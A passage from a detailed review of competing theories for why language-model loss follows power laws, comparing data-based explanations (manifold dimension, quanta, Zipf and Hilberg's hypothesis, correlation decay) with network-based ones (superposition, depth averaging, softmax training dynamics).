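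The mismatch gets worse with newer estimates of the exponent. The figure of 0.076 comes from a formula with no term for irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues included one and found 0.35, which implies a d of about 11, roughly an eighth of the measured value. The measured value may be wrong, since the neighbour method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* raises the more basic objection that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold. Sharma and Kaplan look for one in the network's internal activity, but a manifold found there may depend on the network as well as on the text.

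In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from parameters to data. As a training set grows to D examples, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that fits the examples and varies smoothly between them becomes more accurate as this distance shrinks. They proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d), but they expect it to fall as about D^(−4/d) in typical cases.

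They distinguish this from the case where a small network already has far more examples than it can use. Extra examples then only average out sampling noise, and the loss approaches its final value with an exponent of 1 whatever the task, so the exponent gives no information about the data. In their image experiments, merging the categories into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while switching to different images or adding noise changed it a lot, as a theory based on the geometry of the inputs should predict. On standard image collections, however, the measured dimension was much less clearly linked to the exponent than on artificial tasks.

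In the geometric theory, a network's design can matter only through d. Sharma and Kaplan thought this fitted the evidence, citing results in which LSTMs and transformers scaled similarly over a large range of sizes. Gundlach and colleagues later found clearly different exponents for the two. The theory could account for the difference if transformers find a lower-dimensional surface in the same text, but Sharma and Kaplan left that measurement to others.

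### Strong and weak patterns

Statisticians often describe a dataset by its main patterns of variation. In a collection of portraits, the strongest pattern might be overall brightness and the second strongest might be the direction of the light, followed by thousands of progressively weaker ones. The spectrum of the data is the list of these patterns' strengths. In many natural datasets, the spectrum follows a power law, with the strength of the i-th pattern proportional to i^(−(1+a)).

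A model that captures the N strongest patterns misses all the weaker ones. Their combined strength is approximately

1/(N+1)^(1+a) + 1/(N+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ N^(−a)/a

so the error that remains is a power law in N. If a is 0.5, the missing patterns add up to 0.2 after the first hundred and to 0.02 after the first ten thousand.

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) turned this idea into a model whose loss they could calculate exactly. They generated data from many hidden factors whose strengths followed a power law. Instead of a full network, they used a fixed set of random nonlinear features and trained only the final step that combines them.

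The scaling law disappears from the model if all the factors have the same strength. A purely linear model trained on power-law data also behaves incorrectly, because it can have no more features than the data have inputs. For pictures with 1,000 pixels, the limit is 1,000 features. Nonlinear features combine the pixels in new ways and extend the data's power law beyond that limit. Maloney and colleagues presume that this ability is an important reason why transformers scale so well, but they did not test the idea.

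The model from Maloney and colleagues also predicts a point at which scaling stops. Once the number of either parameters or training examples exceeds the number of hidden factors, the power law breaks down and the loss can level off. Nobody had seen this in experiments on language models, and the researchers did not know how many factors natural text has. A theory that predicts where a curve will bend is more useful than one that predicts an endless power law, but nobody can test this prediction without a way to count the factors.

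They also found that the best number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples, which agrees with the advice of Hoffmann and colleagues. Roughly, each extra example reveals one more factor, and the model needs one more parameter to represent it. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because language models learn their own features, whereas this model's features are fixed and its exact solution is equivalent to training with unlimited compute.

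The spectral and geometric theories are closely related. A smooth function on a surface can be written as a sum of increasingly fine ripples, and Bahri and colleagues use a result by Hermann Weyl to relate the strength of these ripples to the surface's dimension, d. The exponent a is then inversely proportional to d and is the same for parameters as for data. This also shows how data with few dimensions can contain very many patterns, since even a two-dimensional surface can have endlessly finer ripples.

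### Skills in order of use

A smooth surface is a good description of image data, because a small change in lighting changes the picture only slightly. But much of what a language model learns seems to come in separate pieces. For example, a model either can or can't name the capital of Mongolia, and learning the capital of France doesn't help it do so.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that all of a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. Some quanta are useful in almost every sentence, while others matter only once in a billion tokens. Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the frequencies follow a power law.

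Suppose a passage requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and each missing skill adds the same loss whenever it is needed. After a model learns the n most common skills, the remaining reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. This is the same sum as for the spectrum, so it is proportional to n^(−a). If a is 0.5, learning a hundred times as many skills cuts the reducible loss to a tenth. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and a is the size exponent.

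The exponent for data is different. A network presumably needs some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. With D tokens, it learns the skills whose frequency is above some multiple of 1/D, and the number of these skills grows as D^(1/(1+a)). The loss then falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). When a is 0.5, the data exponent is one third.

Michaud and colleagues checked the theory on artificial datasets, then studied how the scaling curves of large language models break down into parts. The theory appeals to many researchers because it allows the overall curve to be smooth while individual skills change suddenly. But it does not predict the value of a, which would require a list of the skills in ordinary text and their frequencies. Researchers have not agreed on what counts as one skill.

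The theory can be tested without counting individual skills, because it predicts how the two exponents are related. For a size exponent of 0.34, it predicts a data exponent of about 0.25, fairly close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed much the same data and found exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, where the theory would predict 0.26 for data. Their results fit the geometric theory of Bahri and colleagues better, since it predicts equal exponents. Correcting the fitting procedure therefore changed which theory the Chinchilla runs seem to support.

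The evidence from the Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens, has a similar weakness. Michaud and colleagues fitted the models' losses without an irreducible loss term, and including one nearly doubles the exponent, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*.

### From word counts to loss

Linguists have known for over a century that word frequencies follow a power law. According to Zipf's law, the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) tries to derive neural scaling from this law in steps and states the assumptions behind each one.

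The first step leads to Heaps' law, which describes how a text's vocabulary grows. A reader of a long book keeps meeting new words, but less and less often. If Zipf's law holds with an exponent slightly above 1, the number of different words in t tokens grows as t^β, where β is less than 1. If β is 0.8, a text ten times as long has about 6.3 times as many different words, and the chance that the next word is new is 37 percent lower.

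Hilberg's hypothesis describes how the entropy of a passage grows with its length. Entropy measures the passage's total unpredictability, and equals a perfect predictor's average loss added up over all the tokens. If every token were equally unpredictable, entropy would grow in proportion to the passage's length, t. Hilberg proposed that entropy also contains a slower-growing part, proportional to t^β with β less than 1, which represents information that a reader has to learn once and can then reuse.

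Dębowski connects Heaps' law to Hilberg's hypothesis through an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. Each token names a numbered fact and states whether it is true. The numbers follow Zipf's law, and a coin flip permanently decides whether each fact is true. A reader who meets fact 5,207 for the first time can't predict whether it is true and incurs a loss of one bit, but later mentions add no such loss because the reader already knows the answer. The extra loss after t tokens, in bits, therefore equals the chance that the next fact is new. By Heaps' law, that chance is about t^(−(1−β)), which is a scaling law for data.

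This is essentially the quanta theory in different terms. Dębowski notes that he described the process before Marcus Hutter rediscovered it for machine learning in 2021, and that Michaud and colleagues later used it.

Real text satisfies the assumptions less neatly. Shuffling the words of a novel leaves Zipf's and Heaps' laws intact but destroys the long-range dependence that Hilberg's hypothesis describes. The derivation therefore needs more than word frequencies: the words must also refer to something consistent that a reader can learn. Dębowski assumes this by giving his source a fixed set of facts, each of which adds some information to the earlier ones. He regards the Santa Fe process as an idealisation of meaning in text and leaves a more general proof for later.

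The final step, from Hilberg's hypothesis to neural scaling, gives upper limits on the exponents instead of exact values. Under further assumptions, the data exponent is at most 1 − β and the size exponent is at most (1 − β)/β. Other researchers estimated β at about 0.8 by compressing texts of up to billions of tokens, which makes the limits about 0.2 for data and 0.25 for size.

The exponents reported by Kaplan and colleagues are below these limits, but those reported by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Besiroglu and colleagues exceed both. Either the assumptions fail or β is wrong for the text used. β could well be wrong, because a compression program misses many regularities that a language model would find. Hilberg's own estimate of β, based on scant evidence from passages of up to 100 characters, was 0.5, which would allow a data exponent as high as 0.5. The limits are therefore too uncertain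 to forecast how far scaling can go. Dębowski also notes that published exponents vary widely, sometimes within a single study, and doubts that a theory of this kind can account for all the variation.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, go further and predict the data exponent. In their theory, a network improves with more training text mainly because it can use words further back. Their formula uses two measured properties of the text and has no adjustable constants.

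One property of the data is how quickly the statistical connection between words weakens with distance. "Once" makes "time" more likely three words later but has little effect a hundred words later. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the two appear n tokens apart with how often they would do so by chance. The strongest such correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). This β is unrelated to the β in Heaps' law.

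The other property is how much extra context helps prediction. Someone who has seen only the last word of a passage is less sure of the next word than someone who has seen the last twenty. The uncertainty falls towards a floor as the number of visible tokens n increases, and the gap above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ).

A finite text also contains accidental correlations. In a text of P tokens these have a size of about P^(−1/2), so a network can detect a real connection at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than that. The greatest usable distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction horizon, therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance:

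L − H ∝ (horizon)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

Here L is the loss and H is the irreducible loss. The predicted data exponent is γ/(2β).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the horizon about 3.7-fold and cut the reducible loss by about 35 percent. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each dataset and found that the loss fell at close to the predicted rates. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within the uncertainties, when they fitted all eight points of the curve. On TinyStories, it agreed when they fitted up to ten of the first twelve points.

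To check the mechanism in more detail, Cagnetta and colleagues also plotted, for each n, how the loss on predictions from n tokens of context fell as the training text grew. The curves differ a great deal because longer contexts need more text before they help. When they rescaled the axes using γ and β, the curves nearly coincided. This is much stronger evidence than a single matching slope, since a theory with the wrong mechanism would be unlikely to line up so many curves at once.

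The prediction depends more on neural networks than the formula suggests. Nobody can count how often every possible twenty-word context occurs, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several transformers and two other kinds of model gave consistent results, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. But the method still requires a well-trained model to predict how the loss of other models will fall.

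The correlations also deviate from a single power law. On WikiText they follow one slope up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different slope beyond it, and Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used only the first slope. Their largest datasets gave a horizon of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and accept passages of more than 100,000 tokens. A different slope at long range would change the exponent. The theory does not cover the exponents for model size or compute.

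Comparing these predictions with the data exponent of 0.37 from the Chinchilla runs would be misleading, because the text is different and the rescaled curves are drawn as if the uncertainty fell towards zero, which tends to make exponents smaller. Applying the theory to the Chinchilla result would require measuring γ and β on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

The network's design still matters in this theory. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks, and models that simply count word sequences, to learn too slowly within the horizon to follow the formula. They suspect that many deep designs share the same exponent and differ only in their coefficients. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks can improve faster than the formula predicts, so a better exponent may be possible for natural text.

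### Scaling without a power law in the data

If a power law in the data causes the one in the loss, the loss should not follow a power law when the data lacks it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports an experiment with such data. The researchers made a random network of about 8,000 points joined by about 53,000 links, then generated sequences by following randomly chosen links from point to point, with each point serving as a token. No point was much more common than the others, and correlations decayed exponentially with distance, so the sequences contained no power law of the kind these theories rely on.

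Small transformers trained to predict the next point showed a scaling law anyway. The exponent averaged 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. A power law fitted the results better than an exponential curve, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and about a twenty-fourth for data.

The researchers then trained two-layer transformers on data progressively closer to real language: first sequences that preserved only the frequencies of neighbouring word pairs, then text generated by small language models, and finally educational web pages.

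| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks with no power law | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Word pairs from real text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponent falls by half as the sequences become more like real text, though the last step makes no difference. The data exponent changes much less after the first step. The training data therefore strongly affects how fast a network improves, even though a scaling law can appear without a power law in the data.

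This counts most heavily against the claim that a scaling law must reflect a power law in the data. The data could still determine the particular exponents found for language. Some scaling is expected even when the data have no interesting structure. Learning a random walk amounts to filling in a table of probabilities, and estimating them by counting steps would make the reducible loss fall as 1/D because of sampling noise. The transformers improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75 that nobody has derived. The mechanism of Cagnetta and colleagues can't explain it, because a random walk's next step depends only on the current point, so a longer horizon doesn't help.

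The random-walk results are also less robust than those for language, because they depended on a careful search for training settings and the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included. The researchers suggest that using the best possible optimiser for each model size might remove the power law in size, because small models often fail to learn things they have enough parameters to represent. They also suggest that power laws may develop inside the network during training. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is one proposed mechanism that doesn't need a power law in the data.

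### Where the structure comes from

Even if these theories are right about language, they explain one regularity in terms of another. Dębowski says that deriving neural scaling from Hilberg's hypothesis still leaves the need to explain why text obeys that hypothesis.

He offers two possible explanations. Text may describe an effectively unlimited world in which people mention some facts far more often than others, so a reader keeps finding new facts, but less and less often. Or, more mundanely, the new information may come from a growing vocabulary, because words have largely arbitrary forms that a reader has to learn one at a time. This could happen even if the text conveyed little else. Both explanations could be true. Zipf's law doesn't help decide between them, because it has many competing explanations of its own. Some involve meaning or efficient communication, but random typing would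 also produce it.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) looks for an explanation of the curve that would apply to images and speech as well as text. Brill represents every possible input as a point on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same rule can handle both. Linked points form clusters, and each cluster is a separate subtask for the network. The size of the clusters depends on the fraction of neighbours that are linked. Physicists study such systems in percolation theory, for example to work out when water can seep all the way through porous rock.

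With few links, the clusters are small and isolated. Above a critical fraction, one giant cluster spreads across the whole grid. At the critical fraction, clusters of all sizes exist, and in a grid with many dimensions the size of the k-th largest is proportional to k^(−2). This is the quanta theory with a equal to 1, but here the power law follows from the model. Well above the critical fraction, the giant cluster behaves like the single surface in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. Brill thus treats the two theories as describing different kinds of data.

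Nothing in the model forces real data to be near the critical point, so Brill argues that people select data that are. Far below that point, inputs have so little in common that a network can only memorise them. Far above it, everything depends on everything else in too many dimensions for a network to learn efficiently. Only data near the critical point are both worth learning and feasible to learn, so people train networks on those data. As a hint that language might fit the model, Brill cites a study of many languages that found almost disconnected clusters of closely related concepts.

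The measured exponents are not enough to confirm or refute this. The data exponent should be 0.5 at the critical point, but Besiroglu and colleagues found 0.37. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still use data somewhat more efficiently. The predicted size exponent is 1 if every parameter adds equally to a network's capacity, but about 0.39 if capacity grows only with the network's width, so the measured value of 0.35 could be far below the theoretical limit or close to it.

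Brill's experiments matched the theory well, but they used simulated clusters and a simple program that predicted each value from the nearest known one. The program also received a complete map of every cluster, whereas a neural network would have to discover the clusters. The links in the model are random, which may not describe well how meanings relate. Nobody has measured how close real text is to the critical point.

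Selection can at most explain why the datasets researchers choose have this structure. This explanation works less well for language, which people used long before anyone trained a network on it.

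## Theories that trace the curve to the network and its training

The small transformers that learned random walks improved along a power law even though their data contained none. This suggests that scaling laws may come partly from how networks store, process and learn information. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT have developed this idea with collaborators in a series of papers. They divide a language model's reducible loss into parts due to limited width, depth and training, and derive a power law for each. The three laws should depend little on the fine structure of the text.

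### Width and overlapping directions

A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. The list can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space, and the network stores a feature, such as "this passage is in French", as a direction in that space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a language model needs to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition.

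Overlap between directions causes errors. Multiplying two directions number by number and adding up the results measures their overlap, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. If "French" and "violin" overlap by 0.1, a passage about violins also makes the network register a tenth of "French", a squared error of 0.01.

The typical size of this error depends on the width. A direction has length 1, so the squares of its m numbers add up to 1 and average 1/m. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along "French", the overlap of "violin" with "French" is the first number of "violin". Its square is about 1/m if the two directions are unrelated. Arranging the directions carefully doesn't help much, because when there are far more features than dimensions, the largest overlap is always at least about 1/√m. The squared error therefore falls as 1/m, so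 doubling the width halves it.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this reasoning on a toy model adapted from one by Anthropic. Each artificial example was a list of up to 10,240 features, most of them switched off. The network had to compress the list into m numbers and then reconstruct it. The researchers controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay made the network keep directions for the most common features and drop the rest. Reversing it, so that training pushed every direction towards length 1, made the network store nearly all the features with some overlap.

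With weak superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in the quanta theory, and it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. But when frequency fell faster than about the 1.5th power of a feature's rank, the loss exponent rose above 1 and depended on the data again. If tokens are representative of everything a model stores, real text is below that threshold, because its token frequencies fall with a power close to 1.

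Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the models' token directions fell roughly as 1/m, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Random directions would show the same overlap pattern, which weakens that result as evidence. The loss result doesn't isolate the effect of width, because developers usually make wider models deeper as well. It is also unclear why language models develop strong superposition when the toy model needed reversed weight decay to do so.

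### Depth and averaging

Extra layers could help in at least three ways. Each layer could build on the one before, with early layers handling grammar and later ones handling meaning. The layers could approximate a smooth path from input to output, following it more closely when there are more of them and each takes a smaller step. Or they could all make roughly the same correction, each with its own error, so that the errors partly cancel.

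Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for signs of each by measuring how far every layer of the Pythia models rotates a token's vector. The first and last layers rotated it by nearly a right angle. In one model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers each rotated it by a similar small amount for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper models these rotations were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. If the layers built on one another, a deeper model should keep the early layers largely unchanged and add something new at the end. Successive rotations were also largely unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path.

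Suppose, as in the averaging explanation, that each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of the answer, with an independent error of typical size s/ℓ. Independent errors add up in proportion to the square root of their number, so the total error is √ℓ × s/ℓ, or s/√ℓ. Near the best possible prediction, loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss from these errors is proportional to 1/ℓ.

A smooth path should give a much steeper law, typically 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers were unrelated, the exponent was close to 1. When its layers were identical, so that it followed a smooth path, the exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. But earlier in training the exponent was near 1 in this case too, so that value alone doesn't prove that layers average.

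They also refitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. These values fit averaging much better than a fully trained smooth path, though the depth exponent is only roughly known.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, suggest why layers might behave alike. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. In their toy task, a network was given many examples with numerical labels and had to find the two most similar to a new example and average their labels. With ordinary, nonlinear attention, the loss fell towards a floor at a rate of about 1/ℓ as the number of layers, ℓ, increased. This held for every data spectrum they tried. With a simplified linear attention, the loss levelled off after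 one or two layers.

On an easier task, copying the label of the closest example, the linear network followed a power law whose exponent changed with the data's spectrum. The network had to learn strong patterns first and needed more layers for weak ones. Nonlinear attention could pick out the closest example directly, so it solved the task with one layer. The data can therefore determine the exponent in one network and have little effect on it in another.

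The main experiment makes averaging almost unavoidable, though, because every layer reads the same fixed examples and the output is mathematically an average of the layers' separate predictions. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of 1/ℓ scaling when they relaxed these restrictions, but they don't have a clear theory for those cases.

### Why training slows down

A language model's last step is the softmax function, which turns a score for each token into a probability. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88 percent. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 raises it to 98 percent. Confident predictions need large differences between scores, and no finite difference gives complete certainty.

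*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this slows training in a predictable way. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) extends this work with a geometric version of the argument that is easier to follow. Suppose a network already ranks the tokens correctly and only has to increase the overall scale of its scores, s. Where the best token is far ahead, its probability is already close to 1 and the loss is almost zero. The remaining loss comes from cases where the scores of the two best tokens differ by less than about 1/s before scaling. The share of such cases is proportional to 1/s, and so is the loss.

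Training changes s at a rate set by how much a small increase would reduce the loss. The slope of 1/s has size 1/s², so doubling the scale halves the loss but makes the scale grow only a quarter as fast:

ds/dt ∝ 1/s², so s³ ∝ t, s ∝ t^(1/3) and loss ∝ t^(−1/3)

Halving this part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training time, measured as the number of training steps weighted by the learning rate.

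The law requires peaked targets, in which a few tokens have most of the probability. When Liu and colleagues used flat targets in a toy model, the loss fell much faster, almost exponentially. The scale must also be far below the value that would match the targets. They estimate that the law begins at a scale of about 4.55 and that matching real text takes at least 6.87. Taken literally, these figures leave only a narrow range of scales in which the power law could hold. But the estimate treats token scores as independent random numbers, which real scores are not, and the matching scale could be higher.

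Public training checkpoints of the Pythia models support the exponent. After Liu and colleagues subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the losses of the different sizes fell along nearly the same line, with exponents very close to one third. The OLMo models behaved similarly. The spread of the Pythia models' scores also grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss kept falling as before. The researchers think the network was by then rotating its directions instead of enlarging its scores. They reproduced this in the toy model with weight decay, but their derivation doesn't cover it.

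Kühn and colleagues do include rotation and the noise that comes from training on individual examples. In their model, the share of wrong answers also falls as t^(−1/3). Gradually lowering the learning rate can speed this up towards t^(−1/2), although the loss then falls more slowly. Correlations among the inputs changed the early part of the curve but not the late exponent. Kühn and colleagues assume that every example has one correct label, and warn that uncertain labels can hide the law. Text often has several plausible next words, so the law may be harder to see in models trained on text, or may end sooner.

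### Neural scaling universality

Liu and Gore add the three parts to the irreducible loss E:

L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/t^(1/3)

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, this formula gives the lowest loss when width and depth grow in proportion. N is then proportional to m³, so both size terms fall as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through fresh text, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D, so the last term falls as D^(−1/3):

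L = E + A/N^(1/3) + B/D^(1/3)

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When compute is split optimally between them, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Halving this loss takes eight times the parameters and eight times the tokens, or 64 times the compute. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a similar figure of about 50 times the compute.

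Liu and Gore call this proposal neural scaling universality, after a term from physics for systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. Changes to the data or the design would usually alter only the coefficients a, b and c. These would still matter a great deal in practice, since they determine the best shape of a network and how much text it needs. Using the Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore estimate that a network's width should be about 64 times its depth, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5 percent. This would explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered.

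The formula gives a loss of 1.949 for a model of Chinchilla's size, using coefficients A = 374 and B = 1,076 from the same runs and a floor of 1.762. That loss is between the 1.921 and 1.974 from the two earlier fits, which let the exponents vary.

Most of Liu and Gore's fits fix the exponents in advance and estimate only the coefficients. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Runs | Width | Depth | Parameters | Tokens or training time |
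|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia, four models | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer, 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The agreement is good for a theory whose exponents were derived without fitting, though the Farseer exponent for parameters is about three standard errors too low. The evidence for separate width and depth laws comes mostly from the Chinchilla runs. For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated three constants from only six models. The Farseer networks all have the same ratio of width to depth, so they can't be used to separate the two effects.

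The choice of runs also affects the result. Liu and Gore left out the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least text and, for the width and depth fit, the two smallest Pythia models. This is reasonable because the theory applies only to large, well-trained networks, but it also makes it easy to dismiss runs that miss the prediction. The earlier fit to about 200 Chinchilla runs gave a token exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34 ± 0.01. The two estimates differ by more than their stated errors, and the predicted value lies between them.

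Other analyses of the same data don't find a single exponent. In Li and colleagues' law for the Farseer runs, the data exponent falls from 0.46 to 0.21 as models grow. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits each size of Chinchilla model separately and finds data exponents of about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41. These fits have more adjustable constants, so they would match the data better even if the exponent were constant. But if the exponent does vary with size, one third is only an average over the runs that researchers happened to choose. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly constrained fits.

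Liu and Gore's position paper presents universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification. One implication is easy to test. If softmax slows training, developers who already have a large and varied enough body of text should be able to keep lowering the loss by training for more steps, even if they reuse the text. Patel and Han give evidence that dozens of passes over a small, excellent dataset work poorly, which suggests that the body of text must be very large for reuse to keep working.

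### Other explanations for the same exponent

In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained small networks to square a number. Sharma and Kaplan's theory predicts an exponent of 4 for this task because the input has only one dimension. Networks with a piecewise-linear activation function matched that prediction at first, but their exponent soon fell to 1. Networks with a smooth activation function had an exponent of 1 throughout.

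Liu and Tegmark attribute the curve to "lottery tickets", small sub-networks that can each do the task reasonably well. A wider network contains more of them and averages their outputs, so the error falls in inverse proportion to the width. Consistent with this, a network with 20 units did about as well as the average of two networks with 10 units each. The idea closely resembles Gwern's conjecture that a large network contains many sub-models whose errors cancel. But Liu and Tegmark have since added a note to the paper calling its theory "questionable", though they stand by the experiments.

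In *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a network's neurons as a resource divided among subtasks. In their toy problems, the loss on each subtask was inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it, and each subtask's share of the neurons stayed constant as the network grew. Doubling the neurons therefore halved the loss on every subtask. They report that a model built on these findings reproduces the Chinchilla law.

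The lottery ticket and superposition theories both predict that loss is inversely proportional to width, and therefore scales as N^(−1/3) if depth grows in proportion to width. This is close to the original Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, but because both theories predict it, the match can't be used to tell which mechanism is responsible. Liu and Tegmark themselves raised the possibility that the match was a coincidence.

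### Changing the data but not the network

If the curve comes from the data, training the same network on different data should change the exponent. Theories based on the network predict instead that only the coefficient should change, so the reducible losses would form parallel lines on logarithmic axes.

Toy models mostly support the network theories. The exponent stayed near 1 across many feature frequencies in the superposition experiments and across all the spectra that Peng and colleagues tried with nonlinear attention. Liu and colleagues found that the one-third time law still held when they gave their softmax model data with a power-law structure. These experiments show that a network can make the exponent insensitive to the data, but the researchers built each toy model to isolate one mechanism, so language models may not behave the same way.

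*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that the exponent for model size in small transformers fell by half as the training data became more like real text, even though the design stayed the same. This looks like the change data-based theories predict. The exponent for data changed less and stayed above one third.

Universality can't easily explain the low size exponent for web text either. In a similar experiment on web text, the networks had two layers and widths from 64 to 2,048, so only the width law should apply. Most of the parameters in such small networks are in the directions for some 50,000 tokens, so the parameter count grows only a little faster than the width. By a rough calculation, a 1/m law should then produce a size exponent between about 0.7 and 1, but the measured value was 0.35. Liu and Gore could reply that two-layer networks are too limited to show the law.

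The same work also contains a result that neither kind of theory predicts. For the same web text, the size exponent was 0.35 with standard settings but 0.50 with a scheme that adjusts starting values and learning rates as networks get wider. The training procedure may therefore affect the exponent too, although the two experiments also differed in passage length and in the number of passages per training step.

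The best evidence for the data theories is the close match between the data exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted, 0.185 and 0.141, and the ones they measured. The two predictions differ by less than twice their combined uncertainty, so they don't firmly establish that the exponent changes from one text to another. But both are well below one third, which conflicts more clearly with universality.

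Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat, softmax has little effect, and the data determine the exponent. Later, the predictions become peaked and the loss follows the one-third law. If so, the loss curve of a single training run should bend from the first exponent to the second when the predictions reach a certain sharpness, regardless of the text.

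A decisive experiment would need artificial text whose structure researchers can adjust and whose irreducible loss they can calculate. The irreducible loss of real text is uncertain, which affects every exponent measured on it. Researchers could create several versions of the artificial text for which data-based theories predict exponents from 0.2 to 0.5, while keeping the vocabulary and the sharpness of the correct predictions the same. They would then train the same set of transformers on each version in a single pass, varying width and depth separately.

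If the amount of text grew a thousandfold, an exponent of 0.2 would cut the data-related part of the loss to 25 percent of its starting value, an exponent of one third to 10 percent, and an exponent of 0.5 to 3 percent. Differences that large would be easy to see. The researchers should also publish their predictions, and their rule for leaving out runs, before training begins.

The reverse experiment keeps the text and changes the network. The nearest existing example is Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers, which found exponents of 0.067 and 0.093. Universality doesn't obviously predict this difference, since an LSTM language model also has limited width and normally ends in a softmax. The LSTM's fixed memory may add another limit, or the networks may have been too small.

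In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu (2026) speculates about designs that would improve the exponent. If layers built on one another instead of averaging, the reducible loss might fall as C^(−1/5). If a model could first narrow the vocabulary to a small group of likely tokens, it might avoid the slowdown caused by softmax and reach C^(−1/3). Liu's most optimistic estimate for a model with both changes, which nobody has built, is C^(−1/2). Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute instead of 64.

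## Whether lower loss explains new abilities

Theories about data and networks are meant to explain why a model's average error falls. According to the scaling hypothesis, larger models also become more intelligent. Even if these theories are correct, they don't explain why a model that predicts web pages slightly better should be able to write a working program.

### The last fractions of a bit

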